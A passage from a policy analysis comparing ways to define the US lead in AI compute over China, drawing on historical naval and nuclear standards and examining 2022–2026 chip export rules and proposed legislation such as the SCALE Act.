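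By 1912, matching the next two European navies would no longer have been enough to protect Britain against Germany, which had the strongest navy on the Continent. Officials had been counting the United States among the powers to be matched to justify building more ships, although no one expected to fight the Americans. Winston Churchill, who was then responsible for the navy, gave Parliament a new standard, recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*. Britain would have 60% more Dreadnoughts than Germany. He called such standards "necessary, though arbitrary guides".

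He then worked out what this meant in ships. German law provided for 12 new Dreadnoughts over six years, two each year. Britain would build 21, alternating between four and three a year, which came to 17.5 for every 10 German ships. For each ship Germany added to its program, Britain would add two. He also offered to match reductions. Germany was due to start three ships in 1913 and Britain five, and if Germany started none, Britain would drop all five. Neither country would have to negotiate or sign anything.

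Churchill thought a 60% standard for new battleships was enough only because Britain also had far more of the older ones. As those lost value, the ratio for new ships would have to rise. Applying the 60% standard to the whole navy would therefore have been misleading. An official today who sets a ratio for chip production while relying on a larger stock of older chips is in the same position, except that older chips lose value much faster.

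Churchill also gave an argument for thinking in absolute margins. He said that navies compare themselves by percentages in peacetime, but battles are decided by subtraction. If each side loses one ship for every ship it sinks, a fleet of 16 that destroys a fleet of 10 has six ships left, and so does a fleet of 106 that destroys one of 100. But he opposed building ships early to widen the margin, because a battleship starts to become obsolete the day its design is fixed. He disparaged "the more the merrier", which is close to the answer Qian inferred from policies in Washington.

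Members of Parliament kept checking the figures. In June 1912 one asked whether Britain was maintaining its 60% margin, and Churchill replied that he had left out the battle cruiser New Zealand and the Australian ships (Hansard, 1912). In February 1913 he confirmed that Britain would have 60% more completed Dreadnoughts than Germany at the end of March (Hansard, 1913). Britain met its standard, but this did not prevent the two countries from going to war eighteen months later.

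### The Washington Treaty's 5:5:3

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were again competing to build battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building for ten years and fix their tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) in the ratio 10:10:6, usually written as 5:5:3.

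Hughes said that he had based Japan's ratio on the fleets as they were, rather than choosing one himself. In a telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo, published by the State Department, he explained that his experts had counted unfinished ships in proportion to how much of each had been built. On that basis Japan had closer to 50% of American strength than to 60%, so he considered his offer "very liberal". The Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). The two counts probably differed in large part because the delegations treated unfinished ships differently.

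Japan wanted 70% because its navy expected to fight the Americans in the western Pacific, close to home, and calculated that it needed at least 70% of their strength to win there. The US Navy had come to much the same conclusion, which is why the American delegation wanted Japan to have only 60%. Because both navies put the threshold at about 70%, no ratio could have made both feel secure. The same could happen with compute if both sides came to believe that a particular ratio decided who would win.

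Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60% over the protests of his officers. He wanted to spare Japan's finances and improve relations with the United States. He also saw that the treaty would make the American fleet smaller and less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In return he asked for limits on naval bases, as JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents* shows from Japanese archives. The final treaty banned further fortification of Pacific islands, which made it harder for the Americans to fight near Japan's coast.

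The treaty set no total for cruisers and other smaller ships, so the argument over ratios for those ships continued. At the London conference of 1930, the Americans offered Japan a 60% ratio in heavy cruisers. Katō Kanji, the chief of Japan's naval staff, objected, according to a newspaper article that the American ambassador, Castle, sent to Washington. The refusal of 70% at the first conference had already alienated many Japanese naval officers, according to a Japan Society review of a book by the historian Sadao Asada. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces how their opposition grew during the 1920s and led to a bitter conflict inside the navy over the London treaty.

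In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the Washington Treaty. It wanted the same upper limit for every navy instead of a ratio, according to Papers Past's *Full Security*. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, replied for the United States that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security but not equal armaments. The treaty expired at the end of 1936. It had limited battleships for almost 15 years, a considerable success. The public ratio made the treaty easy to understand, but it also gave the treaty's Japanese opponents a permanent grievance.

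### Assured destruction and the absolute floor

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, tried to size nuclear forces by what they had to do rather than by matching Soviet numbers. He wanted the United States to be able to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry even after a surprise Soviet attack. He called this capability assured destruction and expected it to deter the Soviet Union from attacking.

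The percentages were a matter of judgement. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, two analysts who worked for McNamara, later wrote that he had chosen them and that the president and Congress had accepted them. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes their figures for the damage from warheads of one megaton each:

| Warheads delivered | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
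|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The first 100 warheads would destroy 59% of industry and the second 100 only another 13%. The analysts concluded that beyond this point, extra warheads would achieve less and less for their cost. That was the main argument for stopping at a fixed level, and it didn't depend on how many warheads the Soviet Union had.

The important number was how many warheads would reach their targets, which is much smaller than the number a country owns. McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) said that 400 delivered weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. McNamara wanted a large reserve because he assumed a "worst plausible case", and he promised to maintain the ability to inflict this damage whatever the Soviet Union did.

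McNamara fixed the amount of damage that American forces had to be able to inflict, but the size of the force this required still depended on the Soviet Union, which could destroy American missiles on the ground or shoot them down in flight. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he considered the possibility that the Soviet Union would have heavy missile defences and missiles that each carried several accurate warheads. To prepare for this, he recommended new Poseidon missiles for 31 submarines and devices to help American warheads get past the defences. He decided not to order a further ten submarines or a new land-based missile yet.

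McNamara did not rely on the floor alone either. In his earlier *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, he had rejected a "minimum deterrence" force that could destroy Soviet cities but not attack Soviet forces, partly because war might break out by accident. He continued to claim an advantage of 3 or 4 to 1 in public for some years, according to *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, a press clipping in the CIA's files. *In the Shadow of MAD*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that William Kaufmann later said assured destruction was mainly "a device to try to fend off the Air Force", which wanted more weapons. If he was right, the standard was useful because it gave a civilian official grounds for refusing them.

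Neither superpower was willing to be inferior, and both kept looking for an advantage despite mutual deterrence, according to the National Security Archive (2021). By the mid-1970s, a US congressional committee had heard that declared American policy was moving from assured destruction towards flexible response, which allowed for limited nuclear war. A critique published by Brookings (2012) calls the old method "comforting and convenient" because it seemed to answer a very hard question with mathematical precision. That criticism of the percentages is fair, since they rested on a guess about what would frighten Soviet leaders. But a ratio also rests on a guess about what is enough, and it has no natural stopping point.

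An absolute floor in compute works best for a task that the leader can finish. For example, once AI systems have searched the power grid's software and engineers have fixed the flaws, searching with twice the compute would probably reveal few more. A leader that needed 60 units of compute for this search gains little security from having 1,000, however much the rival has.

The floor fails when the benefit comes from being ahead. A leader may want 12 months to test a dangerous model before anyone else has one, but its 60 units give it no head start if the rival has 100. A rival with more capacity could also take most of the market for AI services, even if the leader had enough for its own needs.

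Officials would have to revise the floor as well. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a task that takes 60 units of computing power today will take 10 in a year's time. Abiri reports that the cost of running AI models fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Attackers can push the requirement back up by using the same improved algorithms to look for flaws that the defender missed, much as Soviet missile defences would have raised the number of warheads McNamara needed.

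### Where chips differ from battleships

Chips lose their importance faster than warships do. Churchill planned six years ahead and kept old battleships in reserve for the later months of a war. When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than two years old make up only about 16% of all the capacity ever added, so a large stock of them is little use as a reserve against a rival that is buying new ones. But a developer can often get more out of old chips by running a better algorithm on them, whereas nobody could turn an old battleship into a Dreadnought.

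Unlike battleships, which governments owned, most AI chips belong to private companies, which buy them to make money. These companies wouldn't stop at 190 units because a rival had 100, or build 1,000 without enough customers. Churchill could offer to cancel five ships if Germany cancelled three, but an American president who made a similar offer about data centres would have to get private companies to give up business.

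Battleships also had no civilian use, so a larger fleet was clearly a military build-up. The same AI chips can run a shopping assistant, a drug-discovery program or a search for flaws in another country's networks. Limiting a rival's total computing power therefore harms its civilian economy too.

Finally, Britain had no control over German shipyards, but the United States can restrict its rival's supply of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) expects the United States to keep its lead in AI supercomputers for at least another six years, partly for this reason. This control makes the choice of standard matter more, because each unit kept from the rival means the leader can build ten fewer under a 10-to-1 ratio, but only one fewer under a fixed margin. An official who adopts a high ratio will therefore find export controls much more attractive than one who adopts a fixed margin, even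 if both have the same facts about the rival.

### Matching the form to the aim

A fixed margin makes most sense when the two sides' compute cancels out unit for unit, as ships did in Churchill's battles. Suppose the rival uses all its compute to attack computer networks, and each unit ties up one of the leader's in defence. The leader has 90 units left for everything else whether it has 100 against the rival's 10 or 190 against 100. If 90 spare units are enough, a leader that kept a 10 to 1 ratio against a rival with 100 units would build 810 more than it needed. The leader is also more likely to keep up a fixed margin, because it has to add only one unit for each one the rival adds, rather than ten.

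A fixed margin becomes less useful as frontier training runs grow. Suppose a run takes 5 units today and that this requirement grows fivefold each year. A surplus of 90 units is enough for 18 runs now, fewer than four next year and less than one the year after. Anyone who wants a fixed margin for research or training has to keep raising it, and if they raise it in step with frontier runs, it becomes a relative standard.

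The case for a relative standard is that many advantages depend on proportions. If a leader has 100 units of computing power and its rival grows from 10 to 100, the leader needs 1,000 units to keep the same lead in time. Keeping only its original margin of 90 units would leave it with 190 and a much shorter lead. Its share of the two sides' combined capacity would also fall from 91% to 66%, which matters if it wants to serve most of the world's users. A fixed margin therefore preserves neither advantage as the two sides grow.

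A ratio suits a leader that wants a larger share of research or the market. A leader that wants time to slow down does better to promise a lead in months and recalculate the ratio whenever the rival's growth changes. If the rival slows from fivefold growth a year to a doubling, a 12-month lead requires a ratio of only 2 instead of 5, and a leader that insisted on 5 would have a longer lead than it had planned to use.

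A pegged threshold suits a leader that wants to keep selling chips, but it protects the lead only while the rival makes few chips itself. Suppose a frontier training run takes 50 units of computing power. If the rival can make 10, sales that match its output bring it to 20, too few for the run. Once it can make 25, the same rule lets it buy another 25, which is enough.

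## How US export rules have defined the lead

Before 2022, American officials generally tried to keep China a generation or two behind in important technologies. As US technology advanced, the limit on what American companies could sell rose with it, an approach known in Washington as the "sliding scale". In 2018, for instance, the first Trump administration withheld only a limited set of the newest manufacturing equipment from Chinese chip producers, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, and put extra restrictions on a few companies it saw as security threats. The sliding scale aimed for a lead in time, counted in product generations, and did not limit how many older machines or chips China could buy.

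### "As large of a lead as possible"

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the end of the sliding-scale policy. He said a "relative advantage" was no longer enough and the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in computing, biotechnology and clean energy. *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (Klumpp and Hensing, 2024) gives two reasons for the change. Sullivan and his colleagues thought these technologies multiplied military strength as well as prosperity, and they had concluded that only China had both the intent and, increasingly, the power to reshape the international order.

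The administration tried to widen the lead by spending heavily at home, including $52.7 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act for American chipmaking and research, and by restricting what China could buy. Klumpp and Hensing judge that these measures extended the American lead at extreme cost, but that the evidence is too patchy to show whether they made the United States safer. They also point out that officials never clearly defined national security or what made a technology critical. Without those definitions, nobody could say when the lead was large enough.

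An official cannot apply "as large as possible" to a licence application, so BIS, the export-control bureau of the Commerce Department, set fixed limits on chip performance in October 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The two rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy and make advanced chips that BIS called "critical for military advantage".

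Nvidia's sales to China show how such a limit works. After the first rule, Nvidia could still sell the H800 there. When BIS lowered the limit, Nvidia offered the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic, until Washington stopped those sales too. Each time, Chinese buyers could take as many of the permitted chips as Nvidia would make. A fixed limit widens the gap in chip quality without further effort, because American chips keep improving, but it doesn't determine how much compute China ends up with.

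### Allocations by country

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration added limits on quantity through the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers. America's closest allies could buy chips freely, China and other embargoed countries were still denied them, and most other countries got an allocation. The allocations covered 2025 to 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. They were partly meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining through other countries the chips they couldn't buy directly.

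An allocation of this kind is a fixed ceiling, so its share of the world's compute shrinks as the total grows. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, an allocation equal to 1% of the world's stock at the start equals only 0.16% two years later. A country that had kept to its allocation would have fallen further behind each year, whether or not it had any dealings with China.

This approach was never tested in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule's worldwide licence requirement, according to the law firm Covington (2026). BIS formally rescinded the rule, including the country tiers, in November 2026.

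### Half of what Americans buy

The second Trump administration went back to relative standards, but officials did not agree on what to measure the limit against. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended sales of the H20 by saying it was only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Later the administration reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. Both standards tie exports to American progress. At Nvidia's usual pace, an 18-month-old chip is about half as fast as the newest one. Under an 18-month rule, the chips available to Chinese buyers would improve as quickly as American ones, even if Huawei advanced slowly.

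BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, adopted in January 2026, combines a limit on chip quality with a ratio. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,832, easily qualifies. The B300, at 60,000, does not, and neither would the B30A that Nvidia proposed for China, at about 30,000. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a company can't design a new one just below the limits.

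The ratio applies to each product separately:

TPP of the product exported to China and Macau ÷ TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States ≤ 50%

Sellers count American shipments from the first commercial sale to the date of the licence application. The applicant supplies the figures, and BIS promises to check the relevant parts "routinely", by whatever methods it thinks fit. An independent American laboratory tests the performance of sample chips from each shipment, but it doesn't check how many the company has sold. The seller must also certify that exports won't delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers.

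If a seller meets these conditions, officials review its application case by case and may still refuse it. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies. The easier policy also covers only exports from the United States. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia must first import them into the United States for testing, and Covington expects it to pay a 25% tariff on those imports.

This ratio is easy to apply because a company knows what it has sold, so nobody has to estimate Huawei's output or the number of smuggled chips. But it doesn't control the ratio between the two countries' stocks, which can rise or fall while the seller keeps to the 50% limit. Suppose again that the leader has 100 units of compute and the rival has 10. If H200s make up 20 of the leader's units, the rival may buy 10, and the leader's advantage falls from 10 to 1 to 5 to 1. If they make up 40, the rival may buy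 20, and the advantage falls to 3.3 to 1. If the rival buys 10 and the leader then adds 150 units of newer chips that the rival can't buy, the advantage rises to 250 to 20, or 12.5 to 1.

The count is also cumulative, so Chinese customers can use up an allowance built over years of American purchases all at once, and chips that American buyers have since scrapped still count. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the rule could allow as many as 2 million sales to China. Two million H200s would bring the compute inside China to about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, based on ChinaTalk's figures. Using the US stock at the end of 2025, the American lead would fall from 7.9:1 to 3.8:1.

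BIS may not regard this as a failure, because it says the conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Taken literally, that aim allows any US lead, however small. If BIS raised the quality limit so that every American chip qualified, the rival in the example could buy 50 units. Together with the rival's own 10, these would leave the leader ahead by only 1.7 to 1.

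### Moolenaar's rolling threshold

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), had proposed a stricter combination five months earlier, in an August 2025 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

He wanted a "rolling technical threshold" that would let American companies export chips no more than marginally better than the best one China produces "at a commercially relevant scale". Officials would compare chips on four measures that BIS already uses: TPP, performance density (roughly, TPP for a given area of silicon), the speed of the links between chips, and memory bandwidth. The intelligence agencies would assess China's chips and production capacity each year, and the threshold would change with their findings.

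Moolenaar saw that this would not be enough, since China could still buy an unlimited number of permitted chips, which he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He therefore also proposed an aggregate cap, under which China's own production plus the chips American companies sell there should come to no more than 10% of American compute. BIS would consider how much each licence added to that total.

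The letter is less clear about how to count China's compute. Moolenaar describes the cap as a limit on China's aggregate compute, which suggests a stock, but then adds up production and sales, which are flows. His sum leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. He wanted chip-by-chip limits for rented compute too, with cloud companies keeping logs and blocking anyone who attempted a frontier training run. He did not say whether rented chips would count toward the 10%.

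He also hoped for an "ever-widening gap" between the two countries. Under a 10% cap, the gap in units does widen, from 90 when the leader has 100 to 900 when it has 1,000, but the ratio stays at 10 to 1.

Moolenaar endorsed Lutnick's goal of keeping more than half of the world's AI compute in the United States, though it is a far weaker standard. Epoch AI estimates the American share at about 72%, so the goal would allow it to fall by about 20 percentage points. If it fell that far and China held all the rest, the two countries would be close to parity and the goal would still be met.

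Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the intelligence agencies should do the count, because those agencies aren't set up for this sort of commercial research. They also think a yearly count makes errors more harmful, because the government would approve or block a whole year of orders based on a wrong count before anyone corrected it.

### The SCALE Act

In April 2026 Moolenaar introduced a tighter version in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 8306, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. The Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence would have 180 days to publish measures of chip performance, including at least processing power, memory and the speed of the links between chips. They would then report to Congress on how many chips China and other "countries of concern" have. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce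 Department would set two limits, one on the quality of each chip and one on the total.

#### The limit on each chip

American companies could sell chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best Chinese chip that passes a volume test. A chip passes if China is producing it steadily, in numbers that could meet at least 25% of the yearly demand for AI hardware among all the buyers the bill covers. This prevents a few powerful prototypes from raising the limit. If no Chinese chip passes, the department must deny every application.

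That could easily happen. The bill leaves the department to estimate demand, but a rough guess is Huawei's expected 2026 output of 1.5 million chips plus the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered. Huawei's biggest product that year is the Ascend 950PR, at 750,000 units, or 21% of the total. Its share of computing power is only about 13%, because each 950PR performs about half as many operations a second as an H200. Both shares are below 25%, and counting demand for other chips would lower them further. By computing power, the 950PR would meet the threshold only if officials put China's yearly demand at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents or less. The pegged threshold could therefore begin as a complete ban.

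The definition of Chinese production makes the test even harder. A chip counts only if a company in a country of concern designed it and a factory in China fabricated it. Many of Huawei's 910Cs contain processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan, so these chips would presumably not count.

If the 910C passed anyway, sales that BIS's January rule allows would have to stop. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, so it would be well over the 110% limit on both.

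As Huawei moves production from the 910C to the 950PR, the best Chinese chip made in volume could get worse as measured by TPP. The 950PR performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C. The bill seems to have been written with such a case in mind, since the limit can't go down from one year to the next unless the department explains to Congress which security threat requires it.

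#### The 5% cap

The second limit is an aggregate cap of 5%, half the figure in Moolenaar's letter. The department would apply a presumption of denial to any licence that would take "adversary AI hardware" above 5% of the hardware "physically present in and intended for use within the United States". The first limit makes denial compulsory, but this one is weaker because an applicant with strong enough reasons could still persuade officials to make an exception.

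A 5% cap requires a US lead of at least 20 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the present lead between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, so China already has between 8% and 11% of the American total. Officials would therefore apply a presumption of denial from the day the cap took effect. Congress is unlikely to set a cap that stops working once China has passed it, although a licence arguably can't "cause" China's share to exceed 5% if it already does.

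The bill's count is also broader than most. It covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as well as China, and the Secretary of State could add other embargoed countries. It also includes hardware that companies from these countries can reach remotely. On ChinaTalk's estimates, adding the chips that Chinese developers use abroad brings China alone to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 19% of the American stock. Officials could count much more, because the bill includes hardware that is "accessible" to these companies, whether or not they use it. About 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent worldwide, more than 60% of the American stock. A chip in a Virginia data centre that serves a Chinese customer could count towards both the American and the Chinese totals.

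China's share could fall below 5% without any help from the cap, depending on how much its own factories produce. Suppose the American stock grows 2.5-fold a year from 100 units, while China starts with 10 and adds 4% as much as the United States does each year. After one year the totals are 250 and 16, which puts China at 6.4% of the American stock. After two years they are 625 and 31, or just under 5%, and that assumes no imports, smuggling or rented compute. China's share would then level off at 4%, leaving room for exports worth about 1% of the American stock. If China's factories added 6% as much as the United States instead, its share would never fall to 5%.

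The cap works against another of the bill's aims, to "limit the ability of adversaries to indigenize" their chip industries, partly by filling their markets with American hardware. American companies can't fill the Chinese market while officials are turning down nearly all their applications. Chips below both limits aren't guaranteed a licence, because the bill expressly does not direct the department to approve sales. The bill also repeats BIS's 50% limit for each product on the sales it does allow, but that limit would seldom matter under a 5% cap.

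### A target just below the present lead

Phillips-Robins and Tan take the Trump administration's commitment to exports as given. They suggest that American companies sell only chips that match the best ones widely available in China, in quantities that keep the overall lead at perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. This is a notable change from 2023 to 2025, when Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary on AI and chips and the department was still trying to make the lead as large as possible.

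They do not explain why a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1 is enough. They took the present ratio and lowered it slightly to allow some sales. That is a reasonable way to avoid a sudden change, but anyone who thinks the present lead is too small, or larger than it needs to be, has no reason to accept that number. They do say that the administration should tighten the rules over time, especially if it considers exporting more powerful chips.

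How much could China buy under each proposal? The answer depends on how much it has already. The table uses the American stock of 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and four estimates of China's:

| China's stock | American lead | BIS's 50% rule | Moolenaar's 10% cap | SCALE Act's 5% cap | Phillips-Robins and Tan, at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 12 to 1 | up to 2 million | 240,000 | none | 600,000 |
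| 1.6 million | 9 to 1 | up to 2 million | none | none | 200,000 |
| 1.8 million | 7.9 to 1 | up to 2 million | none | none | none |
| 2.8 million, including chips abroad | 5.1 to 1 | up to 2 million | none | none | none |

BIS's allowance is the same in every row because officials calculate it without considering China's stock. The other limits depend on the estimate of that stock, and Phillips-Robins and Tan's limit goes from 600,000 chips to zero within the range of published estimates.

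These figures also change quickly as the American stock grows. If it grows 2.5-fold in a year, to 36 million, an 8-to-1 ratio would let China have 4.5 million. China would have about 2.3 million if it started the year with a tenth of the American stock and added only Huawei's 880,000. It could then import about 2.2 million, slightly more than the total that the paper calls too generous under BIS's rule. But China would get those chips only after the United States had added more than 20 million of its own, so exports would stall if American construction did.

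### The case for selling and the case for denial

The Trump administration argues that exporting American technology is the best way to win the AI race. When BIS eased its license review policy for chip exports to China, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Revenue from China pays for research on the next generation of chips, and China accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls.

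The more strategic argument for allowing sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch to Huawei's, and their purchases from Nvidia take sales away from Huawei. Dependence could also give Washington leverage, because chips become outdated so quickly that a buyer cut off from new American ones would soon be at a disadvantage.

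Opponents reply that a chip adds to China's computing power whoever made it. Many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s, although administration officials stress that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have overtaken them. With enough H200s, Chinese developers may be able to train and run models that compete with American ones. Moolenaar also argued that Nvidia would gain market share partly at the expense of its own customers. Selling China even moderately better chips than it can make, he wrote, would hurt the American companies that develop AI and rent out computing power, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

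The effect of H200 sales on the US lead depends largely on whether the chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If each H200 that China buys meant one fewer chip from Huawei, sales would not reduce the US lead in compute and would weaken a competitor. In the near term, though, Huawei would probably still sell nearly everything it makes, because its output is limited mainly by memory supply and Chinese demand is well above what it can supply. Even if Chinese buyers stopped buying from Huawei altogether, 2 million H200s would replace only the 880,000 H100-equivalents Huawei expects to produce in 2026, leaving China with a net gain of 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Replacement is more plausible over several years, since Huawei's suppliers may invest less if they expect Nvidia to take the market.

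This makes it hard to meet both of the requests in Moolenaar's letter, to keep China dependent and to impose a 10% cap. To keep China dependent, American companies have to sell enough chips to discourage Huawei, but the cap leaves room for at most 240,000 chips, according to the table. Their combined computing power would equal about a quarter of Huawei's yearly output, which is unlikely to drive Huawei out of business.

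### What China has bought so far

The 50% rule has not yet limited anyone's sales. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from licensing records that a House committee chairman released. If all the chips were H200s, the licensed chips alone would equal about 6% of the American stock at the end of 2025, more than the SCALE Act would allow China to own in total.

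None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, but some did later. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, only about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason.

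Beijing had been holding up sales too. It restricted imports of the H200, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong would be hard to count under an aggregate cap. The SCALE Act treats Hong Kong as part of China but counts only hardware "installed" there, which excludes chips in a warehouse. The 600,000 chips' combined compute equals about a third of what ChinaTalk counted inside China at the end of 2025.

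### A fixed limit on rented compute

In November 2026, BIS also restricted remote access to chips, this time with a fixed limit. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to a single site or to linked sites that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It can also apply to chips already in place if the data centre later takes on such a customer. BIS (2026) presents the rule as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

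Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s. Running for 100 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H200s would supply about 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 0.5% of what xAI used for Grok 4, so no one could do a frontier training run as large as Grok 4's within the limit. But it is about two-thirds of the compute DeepSeek used for R1, and the same chips would match R1's total in five months. A Chinese company could also rent from several unlinked data centres, which would be inconvenient for training but not for serving users.

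The new limit is therefore better suited to keeping a rival from training frontier models than to limiting how much AI the rival can run. It doesn't change as either country's computing power grows. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, developers will be able to do far more with 760 H200s in 2028 than they can now, so the limit will restrict them less unless BIS lowers it.

Suppliers also now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American recipients that report each month are exempt, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS no longer sets allocations for these countries, so it can consider each shipment without deciding how much compute each country should have.

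### The measures in the defence bill

Congress is close to passing more controls. Maggie Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the yearly defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The final text had not yet come out. None of the three sets a ratio of compute, as far as the published accounts show:

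| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location of advanced chips, or monitor stocks of them, after export |
| MATCH Act | Restrict more of the chipmaking equipment that American and allied companies sell to China |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would draw a line between generations of chips, much as officials did under the sliding scale. Eastland says its ban on selling Blackwells to China would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would make the ban permanent. After an 18-month ban, Congress or the administration could let China buy Blackwells once American companies had moved on to newer chips, which would amount to a time lead. A permanent ban would keep the line where it is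 as American chips improved. In either case, H200s would apparently stay under BIS's January rule, and its 50% limit would still be the only ratio in force.

The MATCH Act would affect the lead by making it harder for China to produce its own chips. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines that their Chinese customers already own, but its sponsors have softened this to a requirement for permission. If the US export threshold were pegged to the performance of Huawei's best chip, a law like this would also limit the chips American companies may export, because slower progress at Huawei would keep the threshold lower.

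An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and congressional leaders dropped it from the previous year's defence bill. Part of the idea survives in BIS's January rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. Giving American buyers priority doesn't guarantee a lead of any particular size either, because once they have all the chips they want, companies could export the rest to China in any quantity.

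Eastland's list of measures does not include the SCALE Act. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. Moolenaar, or another supporter of a numerical cap in law, would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

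## How a rival responds to a declared lead

A government that says how far ahead it wants to be is also saying how far behind its rival has to stay. The rival may have its own standard, and it may be impossible to meet both.

### Ratios that can't both hold

Suppose the leader, A, insists on having at least r times as much compute as its rival, B, while B insists on at least s times as much as A. Then A must have at least r × B, and B must have at least s × A. Putting the second requirement into the first means that A must have at least r × s × A, which is possible only if

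r × s ≤ 1

Suppose A wants at least ten times B's compute (r = 10) and B wants at least a twentieth of A's (s = 0.05). Then r × s is 0.5, and any ratio of A's compute to B's between 10 to 1 and 20 to 1 satisfies both. If B instead wants at least a fifth of A's compute, r × s is 2 and no ratio satisfies both, because B would accept at most 5 to 1.

B could want a fifth of A's computing power so that it can match A's largest training run. If A has 100 units and puts 10% of them into that run, B needs 10 units to match it. If B can spare only half its computing power for one run, it needs 20 units in all.

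B starts with 10 units, so it builds 10 more. A then needs a total of 200 to restore its ratio, B needs 40 in reply, and A needs 400. Each full round of replies doubles both totals. After five rounds A has 3,200 units and B has 320, so the ratio is still 10 to 1 and B is still dissatisfied.

The product r × s also shows how fast a race will go. For the American and Japanese navies of the 1920s, with their rival figures of 60% and 70%, r × s was about 1.17, so each round would have added only 17%. Fixed margins produce an even slower race. If A wants to be 90 units ahead and B refuses to be more than 50 behind, each round adds 40 units to both sides, regardless of their size.

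### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described this kind of spiral with two equations. They appear in a review by Smith (2020), *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries' arms grow. The other symbols can be read for compute as follows:

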